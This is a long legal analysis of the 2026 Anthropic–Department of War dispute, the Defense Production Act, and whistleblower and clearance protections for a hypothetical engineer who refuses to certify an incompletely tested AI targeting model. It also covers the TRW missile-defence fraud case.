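The government's case is stronger than the language of the February announcements suggests. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. If Congress has left a use of force lawful, a supplier that forbids it replaces a public decision with a private one. Amodei accepted much of this argument, saying that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

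The Department also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, but the question alone might make an officer wonder whether it would object next time. Axios reported that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A weapon built from five companies' products could also come with five lists of forbidden uses.

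The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a moderate version of this argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier sells the military something essential and then keeps control over its lawful uses.

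These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and the government does not need "extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", as Lawfare put it. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said there were many. Anthropic has little veto over a customer that can leave, although leaving takes time, and the Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The Department's two incidents are also weak evidence for the far more serious claim that Anthropic might sabotage a model.

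The veto argument is weaker against an engineer who will not sign off on test results. Anthropic wanted to stop the Department from using a product it already had, while the engineer says only that the evidence does not yet support the statement she has been asked to sign. An official who knows this can still accept the model and the risk. Her refusal would block the Department only if its rules made her signature a condition of delivery and nobody else could sign. Telling elected officials that a team has run 300 of 2,000 scenarios takes no authority from them, but they do lose some if a manager finds someone else to sign and the Department never hears about the other 1,700.

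### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth chose the designation over the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on his threat to use the Act. Title I of the 1950 Act lets the President require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it ahead of other work, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Wilful disobedience is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

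It is unclear how far these powers reach into the terms of an AI contract. Under the regulations for priority orders, a company can turn down an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply what was ordered. Anthropic could argue that its two restrictions were regular terms for every military customer. The government could reply that limits on use are not terms of sale in the ordinary sense, or could rely on the Act's more broadly worded power to allocate services. An order to train a new Claude that never refuses a military request would be harder to defend, because that product doesn't exist. Anthropic could also argue that the government was forcing it to express views it rejects. But the Department may not have needed a new model, since the restrictions were only in the contract.

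The engineer's model exists, and her company is already under contract to deliver it. An order to deliver it by a certain date would therefore be fairly easy to justify, and the Act does not require the product to have passed its tests first.

The Act also protects a company that obeys. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the engineer's company delivers the model under such an order, the model mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, and the victims' families sue, the company will rely on section 707. A court might still ask whether the order caused the error or whether the company could have avoided it while still obeying.

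The companies that made Agent Orange for the Vietnam War under orders backed by the Act later settled claims by veterans who said the herbicide had made them ill. Two of the companies then asked the government to reimburse them. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives immunity from liability but does not make the government repay a company that has settled. Even with this further limit, the immunity could weaken the engineer's position inside her company. Fear of a lawsuit is one of the better reasons a manager has to listen to her, and an order under the Act would reduce that fear.

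The government could not use the Act to force a researcher to work. The power to prioritise defence contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. An order would be addressed to her company, so she would not disobey it by declining the task or resigning, but she would risk prosecution if she deleted the model to prevent its delivery. The Act does not stop the company from dismissing her, and an order would give it a respectable reason to do so.

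An order to deliver a model also does not change how many test scenarios were completed. The company could obey by handing over the model with an accurate record showing 300 completed scenarios rather than 2,000, and the engineer could sign that record without saying anything she believes to be false.

### What the case means for an individual researcher

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so Lin's ruling gives the engineer no claim against her company if it dismisses her for criticising its model.

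The engineer might have a claim against officials who pressed the company to remove her because of her public statements. Lin relied on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring the speaker's business partners. The same principle could apply to pressure on an employer. But the engineer would have to prove that her speech was the cause, and officials could answer, as they did in Washington, that they objected only to her refusal. Even if she won, money would be hard to get, because the Supreme Court has refused to let people sue federal officers personally for damages over this kind of retaliation.

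A tester employed by the Department has some First Amendment protection against her employer when she speaks as a citizen on a matter of public concern. Courts weigh her interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its operations. But since *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), this protection has not covered what public employees say as part of their official duties, so it would not cover a test report she was employed to write.

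Anthropic's refusal also depended on its leaders. An engineer there who thought Claude unready for autonomous weapons agreed with her chief executive, but an engineer with the same results and opinion at a company that had accepted the "any lawful use" clause would not have had her employer's support. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would chill "professional debate" among the people who understand the technology best. Lin cited them as evidence of the harm done by the government, but their own employers were not parties to the case, so she did not have to decide what those employers could do to them.

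## Defence contractor employees and the 2026 bill on refusing unlawful orders

The First Amendment does not stop a private company from dismissing an employee for criticising its model, so she needs a statute that binds her employer. The closest is section 4701 of Title 10, which bars defence contractors from punishing employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. It also covers subcontractors, including an AI company that supplies a prime contractor. Section 4712 of Title 41 gives nearly the same protection to employees of contractors for most other federal agencies. Neither section protects employees who refuse an order. Both chambers of Congress voted in 2026 to add that protection, but by early December they had not agreed on a single text.

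### What section 4701 protects

An employee is protected if she discloses information that she reasonably believes is evidence of gross mismanagement of a Department contract, gross waste of the Department's money, abuse of authority, or a breach of a law, rule or regulation related to the contract. She is also protected if she discloses a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a rule.

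The employee has to tell someone on the statute's list, which does not include journalists. Outside the company, the list covers members of Congress and committee staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, and courts or grand juries. Inside the company, it covers a manager or other employee whose job is to investigate, discover or address misconduct.

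The engineer wrote only to her manager. Her company could argue that she told the wrong person, because his job is to meet delivery dates and somebody else deals with misconduct. She would be safer copying in the compliance office or the government official who oversees the contract, although an engineer at a subcontractor may never have met that official.

Current law does not protect her refusal to sign, even if it protects her message. According to a Congressional Research Service summary reproduced in congressdocket's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, current law protects disclosures, and the bill would extend that protection to refusals. Until the bill passes, her employer can lawfully dismiss her for disobeying.

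The False Claims Act may help a researcher who is asked to sign false paperwork. It protects contractors' employees who try to stop their company from defrauding the government, which can include refusing to take part. If the company will be paid only after running 2,000 test scenarios and the team has run 300, the Act might protect her for refusing to certify that the team ran all 2,000, but probably not for refusing to sign an accurate record of 300.

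### From complaint to court

The engineer would first complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, within three years of the reprisal. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege a prohibited reprisal, or repeats a matter the engineer has already taken to another court or agency. The investigation should take no more than 180 days, though the engineer can agree to extend it by up to 180 more.

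The findings go to the Secretary of War, who has 30 days to reject the complaint or grant a remedy. He can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and cover her legal costs. This arrangement is awkward because a Secretary who has told suppliers to hurry, or an official acting for him, would be deciding whether one of them wrongly dismissed an employee who slowed it down.

The employee can still sue the company in a federal district court if the official deciding her complaint denies relief or has made no order after 210 days. She then has two years to sue. An engineer who agreed to the longest extension would have to wait about 13 months for an order, instead of seven, before she could sue. The court decides the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. The court applies the contributing-factor test, which is the easiest for an employee to meet.

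A way to bypass the first stage matters because that stage is slow and seldom ends in the employee's favour. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that most of the inspector general's investigations into reprisals and senior officials' misconduct had overrun their deadlines, though those cases included service members as well as contractors. President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of more than a dozen other agencies, which may make employees trust the office less. If the engineer later goes to court, the company may use an unfavourable report as evidence.

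### Is an untested model a "substantial and specific danger"?

The engineer objects that nobody knows how the model will behave in 1,700 scenarios. Whether that counts as a danger is uncertain, and the best guide comes from the civil service, where the same phrase has protected federal employees for decades.

The Interior Department dismissed Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, after she told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most civil-service cases, said that a tribunal should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A harm that could happen only in improbable circumstances does not count. Chambers had been fairly concrete, saying that accidents were rising on one parkway where two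 officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The board that hears federal employees' appeals ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

The engineer has a strong case on two of the three factors. A mistaken strike can kill people, and if delivery is a week away, the harm could come soon. Likelihood is harder to show. Even if her team chose its 300 scenarios at random, the failure rate could be as high as about 1 per cent. At that rate, a model that identified 2,000 targets in a real campaign would get about 20 wrong. That figure is the top of the range, not an estimate, and the company would add that the military will test the model again and an analyst will check each target.

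Her case is stronger if she can explain why the missing tests matter. If the previous version of the model mistook buses for missile launchers in smoke, and all the smoke scenarios are among the 1,700 untested scenarios, she can point to a known fault, a planned use in which it could kill people, and the lack of evidence that the company has fixed it. A tribunal could reasonably call that specific, but "We have not finished testing" is probably not enough on its own.

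It is also unclear who counts as the "public", because section 4701 does not define the word. Soldiers who might fire on their own side and civilians near a base in the United States have a fair claim to be included. A company might argue that Congress did not have civilians abroad in mind, such as bus passengers in another country. That argument is unattractive, but a court might have to address it.

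The researcher could cite gross mismanagement of the contract as well as danger. Launching a targeting tool after completing 15 per cent of its planned tests might qualify, especially if the company hid the shortfall from its customer. But "gross" is a high standard, and a manager who openly chose speed because the customer had asked for it would have a decent defence.

### The clause on refusal

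Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act in March 2025. It would amend sections 4701 and 4712 in the same way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) has the same clause on refusal as the Senate's versions. The clause would bar an employer from punishing someone for refusing an order that would require her to "violate a law, rule, or regulation related to any contract", or to a subcontract or grant.

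The clause would cover the engineer if her manager told her to record the other 1,700 scenarios as passed, because making a false statement to the government is a crime and this one would concern the contract. The manager could instead ask her to sign an accurate record of the 300, which would leave her no unlawful order to refuse. The clause would therefore protect her if she refused to lie about the tests, but not if she refused to release a model whose tests the company honestly described as incomplete.

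She might argue that a testing rule makes the release itself unlawful. Even if a court accepted that the rule was a "law, rule, or regulation", the order would still have to require *her* to break it, and most existing and proposed testing duties fall on the Department.

The bill also treats danger differently from illegality. It protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but not those who refuse to work because of one. The engineer's employer could not punish her for warning an inspector general that the model might kill civilians, but it could then dismiss her for declining to help deliver the model.

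The bill's clause on disclosure protects what an employee "reasonably believes", but its clause on refusal has no such words. Read literally, the refusal clause protects her only if the order was in fact unlawful, so she would risk her job on a question that lawyers may dispute for years. A court could read a reasonable-belief standard into the clause, but the drafters included one in the next paragraph and omitted it here, which suggests they did not intend it to apply to refusals.

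The word "order" also matters. Pressure to release a model often comes as a question, such as whether the team can finish by Friday. An engineer who resists a hint like this and is then denied a promotion may struggle to identify an order she refused. She could reply to such a question by asking her manager in writing whether he is instructing her to sign.

### Where the wording came from

Federal employees already have the right to refuse unlawful orders, and Congress had to fix it in 2017 after a dispute over a contractor. Timothy Rainey, a State Department employee, oversaw a contract, and his supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he believed that doing so would break the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook on buying goods and services. The Department then took the oversight role away from him.

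When the Federal Circuit decided *Rainey v. Merit Systems Protection Board* in 2016, the civil-service statute, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), protected employees who refused an order that would require them to violate "a law". The court held that "law" meant a statute, so Rainey lost because he had relied on a regulation. The court drew partly on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that had distinguished between "law" and "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same statute.

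Congress responded with the Follow the Rules Act, which President Trump signed in June 2017. The Act added "rule, or regulation" to the provision. The contractor bill copies the longer phrase, which matters because regulations govern so much defence work. Under the pre-2017 wording, a company could have dismissed an engineer for refusing to breach a procurement regulation and argued that she could not cite a statute that the order violated.

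The right is still narrow in the civil service. Under the older rule, an employee should obey an order first and challenge it afterwards, unless the order would put her in danger or cause irreversible harm. An employee who relies on the 2017 provision needs to identify the rule that the order would have made her break. If no rule forbade the act, the older rule applies and her agency may discipline her for insubordination. Her complaint goes to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals against federal staff, and she can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

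A civilian tester at the Department of War therefore has more legal protection today than the contractor's engineer. If a regulation required the tester to run a test and his superior told him to skip it, he could refuse. The engineer might be working on the same model under the same regulation, but has no such right. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam said that millions of contractors do critical jobs for the government without the protections that civil servants have.

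### Officials who ask a company to punish someone

Under current law, a company usually cannot excuse a reprisal by saying that an official asked for it, but it can if the request was a directive that left the company no choice and the official had authority to give it. Government contracts often let officials ask for a person's removal from a project, so a company could try to use this exception to defend dismissing an employee.

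The bill would close the loophole for reprisals requested by officials by declaring that no executive branch official has authority to request one. A programme manager who told an AI company to remove an employee from a contract because she had reported a danger would be exceeding his powers, and the company could not use his request as a defence. He could still ask for her removal because her work was poor. The dispute would then be about his motive, and there might be no written record of the request if he made it by telephone.

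The head of the agency could also "propose appropriate disciplinary action" against an official who made such a request. This power extends only to proposing discipline, the text sets no penalty, and the engineer gets no right to sue the official. The provision would work best against a mid-level officer whose superiors disapproved of his actions. If the pressure came from the Secretary's own office, the Secretary would have to propose discipline for people who were carrying out his wishes.

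### Arbitration

Many American employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, not a court, will decide any later dispute. Under current law, an employee cannot waive her "rights and remedies", which seems to protect her access to a jury. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, read those words more narrowly. Robertson said that his employer, a contractor for the Department of Veterans Affairs, had dismissed him for reporting misconduct. The court sent his claim under section 4712 to arbitration, reasoning that he kept his rights and remedies because an arbitrator could enforce them.

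The bill would add the word "forum", so that an employee could not waive her "rights, forum, and remedies", and would mention arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. As first introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) also had a sentence making such agreements unenforceable for these claims, but the Senate committee removed it. The remaining words probably have the same effect, since forcing the engineer into arbitration would mean enforcing a waiver of her forum, though the deleted sentence would have left employers less room to dispute this.

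A public jury trial about a targeting model would also let Congress and other engineers learn something about how the company tests its products, as far as secrecy rules allowed, whereas arbitration is usually private.

### Who would be covered

The bill replaces "employee" with "protected individual", a wider group that includes former employees who made their disclosure or refusal before they left. This should help an engineer whose old company warns others not to hire her. The definition also includes contractors and subcontractors themselves, so an AI company could apparently complain if a prime contractor punished it for refusing to break a procurement rule. That would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute, because the Department wanted it to accept a contract term and had not ordered it to break the law. It is unclear how a company would use remedies such as reinstatement, which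 Congress designed for people.

The House and Senate disagree about intelligence work. Section 4701 does not apply to intelligence agencies, or to a contractor's employee whose disclosure concerns an intelligence agency's activities or who learned the information while working for one. Several of these agencies belong to the Department of War, including the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone imagery. Finding targets in images is close to the latter agency's core work. If the prime contractor sold the engineer's model to that agency, she could lose all protection under section 4701. A separate law protects intelligence contractors' employees who report to a shorter list of officials, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch and gives employees no clear right to sue.

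The Senate voted to delete the exception, but the text that the House passed in July keeps it. This may be the most important difference between the two versions for someone who works on military AI, because an army unit and an intelligence agency can use the same model, and an engineer may not know which customer's project produced the fault she has found.

### The bill's progress in 2026

Few members of Congress objected to these bills. The House Oversight Committee approved its version, H.R. 5578, by 44 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*. The Senate passed S. 874 by unanimous consent on 29 April 2026, but the bill then remained pending in the House. On 21 May the Senate passed a second bill with nearly the same title, S. 4631, whose text appears in the floor record on congress.wiki (2026).

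The House passed H.R. 5578 on 20 July. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) calls the vote unanimous, but members voted by voice, so nobody recorded a count. Representative Eric Burlison, who led the debate for the Republicans, said the housing department's inspector general had found contractors reluctant to come forward because they lacked protection. The speakers talked mostly about fraud, waste and abuse, and none discussed AI or product testing. This may explain why the clause on refusal suits an accountant asked to falsify an invoice better than an engineer asked to release an inadequately tested model.

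On 30 November the House took up S. 4631, not S. 874. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported that the bill won a voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved it himself, objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote. Two days later the House passed the bill with changes, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026), so it had to return to the Senate before it could go to the President. If the changes were those of the July text, senators would have to decide whether to give up the extension to intelligence work. The engineer could not yet have relied on the bill when the House sent it back, because it was not yet law.

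### How a soldier's duty differs

People sometimes compare an engineer who refuses a release with a soldier who refuses an unlawful order. The soldier has a stronger duty to refuse and risks more by refusing. Military law requires her to obey lawful orders, and disobedience can bring a court martial and prison. It also requires her to disobey an order that is plainly criminal, such as one to shoot prisoners. If she obeys an order that she knew was unlawful, or that any person of ordinary sense would have known was unlawful, she cannot use the order as a defence.

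| Person | Refusal the law protects | If the order was in fact lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineer today | None under section 4701 | Her employer may dismiss her |
| Contractor's engineer under the bill | Refusing to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant | Her employer may probably dismiss her |
| Civilian employee of the Department | Refusing to break any law, rule or regulation | Her agency may probably discipline her |
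| Service member | Refusing an unlawful order | She may face a court martial |

Soldiers carry most of the risk when an order is neither clearly lawful nor plainly criminal. Courts martial presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a judge decides afterwards whether it was. The Pentagon began ordering troops to take an anthrax vaccine in 1998, and several hundred refused. Some argued that the Food and Drug Administration had never properly approved it for protection against inhaled anthrax. In 2004 a federal judge found the approval invalid and halted compulsory vaccination. Two years later, in *United States v. Kisala*, the highest military appeals court still upheld the conviction of a soldier who had refused the vaccine.

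An order to use a poorly tested AI model would probably fall into the same middle ground. A lieutenant told to choose targets with the engineer's model could not easily argue that the 1,700 scenarios the supplier skipped made the order criminal, and she probably would not know they had been skipped. She would have to wait and refuse a particular strike once she could see that the target was a bus.

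## A missile-defence engineer and the problem of secrecy

Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, said in 1996 that the company was overstating how well its software told enemy warheads from decoys. Her lawsuit ended seven years later, after the government withheld evidence as a military secret. The laws on contractors' employees are written as if a worker who loses her job can show a court what she knew, which Schwartz could not do. An AI evaluator with classified test results could run into the same problem. She could also lose her security clearance, with little chance of getting a judge to review the reasons.

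### What Schwartz alleged and how TRW answered

In the mid-1990s TRW was writing software for a "kill vehicle", a device meant to collide with an enemy warhead in space. The software had to distinguish the warhead from any balloons or other decoys around it by the infrared signal each object gave off. TRW hired Schwartz in September 1995, and she helped evaluate a filter meant to extract identifying features from those signals. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Missile Defense* (2002), she told TRW in February 1996 that the filter could not do this. She demanded that the company inform the Department of Defense and Rockwell, which had hired TRW as a subcontractor. TRW fired her in March.

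In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. She wanted TRW to repay about half a billion dollars, according to AFP's *Fired Engineer Says TRW Faked Anti-Missile Test Results* (2000). In CBS News' *A Far-Off Dream?* she said TRW had reported a 99.9 per cent probability of picking out the warhead, and that her tests showed a tenth of the performance the company claimed.

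TRW denied all of Schwartz's allegations and told CBS News that its scientists had devoted years to the project, while she had worked on it for "a mere 40 hours" in her six months at the company. The objection is fair, because someone who sees a small part of a development programme can mistake an early failure for a final one. But Roy Danchick, a mathematician who had spent 16 years at TRW, supported her and said he had watched colleagues trying to "massage the data". In his view, it is fraud to claim that a failed program works, though it is no crime to build one.

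### What later reviews found

In June 1997, fifteen months after Schwartz left, the kill vehicle's sensor had its first flight test, against a mock warhead and nine decoys. She added TRW's reports on this flight to her lawsuit. TRW and Boeing, which had by then taken over that part of Rockwell, called the test a success and the sensor's performance "excellent". But the sensor had not cooled properly and often detected objects that were not there. TRW's claim that its software had picked out the warhead was based on about a third of the signals collected.

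GAO nevertheless concluded that the companies had disclosed the main results and problems in written reports between August 1997 and April 1998. The last report included the disclosure about using a third of the signals. Officials said the companies had told them everything at a meeting in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of it.

Two groups had checked the software for the Pentagon. Nichols Research, a contractor that already advised the project office, ran 48 simulated cases, and the software met its requirements in 45. But the decoys were simple, and Nichols gave the software perfect advance information about what each object would look like. The second group, scientists from federally funded research centres, used flight data, but only the portion Boeing and TRW had already processed. GAO said neither group had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight.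 The Justice Department still relied mainly on their reports when it decided in March 1999 not to join the lawsuit.

TRW took GAO's report as vindication, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* that GAO had found it "acted properly" and had not withheld or manipulated key data. But GAO had avoided the question of fraud. Its lead technical analyst, Ghoshroy (2005), later wrote that Congress had asked whether TRW falsified or covered up results, and that GAO changed the question to whether the companies had disclosed them. He accused his colleagues of favouring the contractors. GAO (2006) replied that three internal reviews had not substantiated his charges and that he had signed off on the report himself. It said it had seen no concrete evidence of fraud but had not tried to decide whether TRW made false claims, because that question was before a court, which never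 ruled on it.

A Pentagon criminal investigator reported "absolute irrefutable scientific proof" that TRW's technology did not work, according to CBS News. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, pointed out that the investigator had relied for technical advice mainly on a scientist with a strong interest in the outcome, so his conclusion deserves some caution. Godfrey, an Air Force research director, was examining the second review group, two of whose members worked at a laboratory run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He cleared them of misconduct but found that the companies and the Pentagon had made overly broad claims about the software, which the flight data had "not fully substantiated".

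Godfrey identified about seven seconds of useful data that the group had left out. In those seconds the software still chose the warhead, but the probability it gave to one decoy rose significantly. The reviews support the charge that the companies oversold an early experiment, but they do not establish that TRW lied. Secrecy slowed down even an institution as powerful as MIT. It wanted to investigate its own laboratory after an inquiry in 2002, but MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges* explains that it could not get access to the classified documents. The Pentagon did not begin Godfrey's investigation until 2006.

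### How the state secrets privilege ended the lawsuit

Schwartz had no lawyer, and the trial judge ruled in *United States Ex Rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc* (Paez, 2000) that only a lawyer could sue on the government's behalf. The ruling gave her 60 days to find one and let her continue to represent herself in the claims about her dismissal. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit, even one between private parties. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and may do so without reading the documents. If the judge accepts the claim, neither side can use the evidence, no matter how badly they need it.

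The case may continue without the secret evidence. But the judge will dismiss it if the plaintiff can no longer prove the basic elements of her claim, if the defendant loses the evidence for a valid defence, or if any trial would risk revealing the secret. Iraqi missiles killed 37 of the crew of the frigate Stark, and relatives sued the makers of the ship's missile defences. In 1991 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Winter, upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit on the first ground, because they could not make a basic case without the secret evidence.

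Schwartz had to compare what TRW told the government with what its software could do. A public trial on that question might have shown an enemy which decoys would fool an American interceptor. TRW would also have needed the secret data to defend itself. The court dismissed the case in late February 2003 (Stephens, 2003, *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case*).

Weeks earlier, Congressman Howard Berman and Senator Grassley, who had strengthened the False Claims Act in the 1980s, had objected to the government's plan. In *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003), Berman argued that a court could hear at least some of the allegations because GAO had written an unclassified report on them. His argument is persuasive about what the companies disclosed and when, but less so about whether the software worked, which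 GAO had left unresolved.

Schwartz also sued Raytheon, which made the rival kill vehicle, and lost in the same way. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit said she had failed to show that the parties could litigate without privileged material. A plaintiff in her position has to explain how a trial could work without the privileged evidence, which she may not be free to describe.

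The privilege depends heavily on trust in the government's statements, and its leading case gives some reason to doubt them. After a B-29 bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force swore that releasing it would endanger secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, Stephens found no obviously sensitive material in it. The report blamed the Air Force for failing to make required changes to the exhaust system. The Supreme Court refused to reopen the case in June 2003 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court will not revisit ‘state secrets’ ruling based on false record*, 2003).

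Criminal courts can reduce the risk of using classified evidence through measures such as unclassified summaries and lawyers with clearances. Richard Horn, a former drug enforcement agent, asked for similar procedures in his civil lawsuit over an alleged wiretap. Judge Royce Lamberth refused in 2004, and the Federation of American Scientists quoted his decision as calling the privilege "absolute". An appeals court later revived the case, Lamberth found that government officials had misled him, and the government settled for $3 million. Horn's experience suggests that secure procedures are worth trying, but no statute requires judges to use them in civil cases. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in 2015 another court dismissed a CIA officer's claims of retaliation and wrongful termination after the agency's director invoked the privilege.

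### Losing a clearance without being fired

After TRW fired Schwartz, the Pentagon let her keep her clearance for three years so that she could help its investigator. She had no right to keep it, and a court would probably not have helped her if officials had revoked it.

The reason is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures and whether the job required a clearance, but not whether the denial was justified. The Court saw a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone can be trusted, and Congress and the President have left such predictions to the agencies. It said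 courts should stay out of these decisions unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

Lower courts have since applied *Egan* to many claims of discrimination and retaliation. A judge usually can't decide whether the official reason for revoking a security clearance was a pretext without also deciding whether it was a good reason, which *Egan* forbids. Some courts still hear claims that a revocation violated the Constitution.

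The invented engineer could lose her career without anyone admitting that her refusal was the cause. Companies must report adverse information about their cleared staff, so her manager might report that she has become careless with classified files. The government suspends her clearance while it investigates, and she can no longer enter the room where the model runs. The company then lets her go because it has no work for her. If she sues, the company will argue that she lost her job because she had no clearance, and that courts cannot review the government's decision to suspend it.

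Her company may be able to end her clearance without the government's help. It can move her to unclassified work, and her clearance will generally lapse after about two years without access. Nobody has accused her of anything, so she has nothing to appeal. Other defence employers will be less keen to hire her, because they would have to wait for a new clearance.

A contractor's engineer has some defences. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his career in the 1950s after the Navy withdrew his clearance on the word of informants he never got to question. He won in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), and the next year President Eisenhower gave contractors' employees the right, in most cases, to a hearing before their clearance was finally revoked. At such a hearing, the hypothetical engineer could show that she had handled her files properly. But the hearing would be about whether she can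 be trusted with secrets, and she might win without proving why her manager reported her.

She could also question whether her job required a clearance. In *Zeinali v. Raytheon* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that *Egan* does not stop an engineer from arguing that his employer kept similar staff who had no clearance. Hossein Zeinali lost because he could not show that Raytheon had done so. Someone at a large AI company might do better, since most of its engineers work on commercial products and need no clearance.

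### The laws against retaliation through clearances

*Egan* left Congress free to provide otherwise, and in 2014 Congress did, but without letting courts review clearance decisions. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 forbids agencies to revoke or deny a clearance because someone lawfully disclosed information to, for example, an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Section 3234 forbids other reprisals in the intelligence agencies, such as dismissal and demotion, and since 2018 it has covered their contractors' employees. Both sections protect people for disclosing information, so neither would protect the engineer's refusal to sign.

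An employee who believes her clearance was taken in retaliation appeals inside the agency. Under the 2014 law, she has to show that her disclosure was a contributing factor. The agency can defeat the claim by showing that it would more likely than not have taken the clearance anyway, which is much easier than giving the "clear and convincing" proof that contractors must provide. The reviewer must also give "utmost deference" to the agency's view of the security threat. She can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy, not order one.

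These remedies have a poor record. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an internal review of 190 complaints of reprisal at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in the employee's favour once, after 742 days. Weak complaints presumably explain some of the other 189 outcomes, but they are unlikely to explain them all. In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the Department gave employees no proper way to allege retaliation when a suspension lasted more than a year. FBI employees usually go unpaid during such suspensions, so many have to resign before anyone decides their case.

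In 2025 the White House openly used security clearances against critics. In April President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had vouched for the 2020 election. The same order suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the company that employed him, and Krebs resigned within days. An AI company that depends on classified work would notice that an employee's dispute with the government can quickly put the company's own clearances at risk.

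Trump had also revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence whistleblowers. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the revocation while Zaid's lawsuit continued, finding that Zaid was likely to show unlawful retaliation. This suggests that *Egan* may not protect an order that openly punishes someone. The ruling would be less useful to an engineer whose file contains an ordinary-looking security concern.

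### Whom an evaluator can tell

An engineer cannot lawfully give a classified test result to a journalist, or even to her own lawyer if the lawyer is not cleared to see it. Disclosing national defence information without permission can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence. Her main lawful choices are to take the result to an inspector general, a congressional intelligence committee or a lawyer with the right clearance.

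The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a way to report to Congress. The engineer takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the engineer can approach the committees herself, but she has to follow the agency head's instructions on how to do so securely.

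An urgent concern includes a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity, so it could cover a model that misreads satellite images. It excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency might say that a dispute over how much testing is enough is one of these. If an army unit uses the same model to choose targets, the work may not count as an intelligence activity. She would then report through secure channels to the Defense Department's inspector general under the contractor statute.

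A complaint can take far longer to reach Congress than the Act's 21 days. An intelligence employee filed one about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, in May 2025, but it reached a small group of congressional leaders only in February 2026, after months of argument over how to share such secret material. Gabbard's office called the allegations baseless. Even 21 days would be too slow if the engineer's model were due for delivery in a week.

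A lawyer could help her choose a route, but few lawyers hold clearances. Even if hers does, the government must agree that the lawyer needs to know the particular secret. The agency she is complaining about may therefore decide how much she can tell her lawyer.

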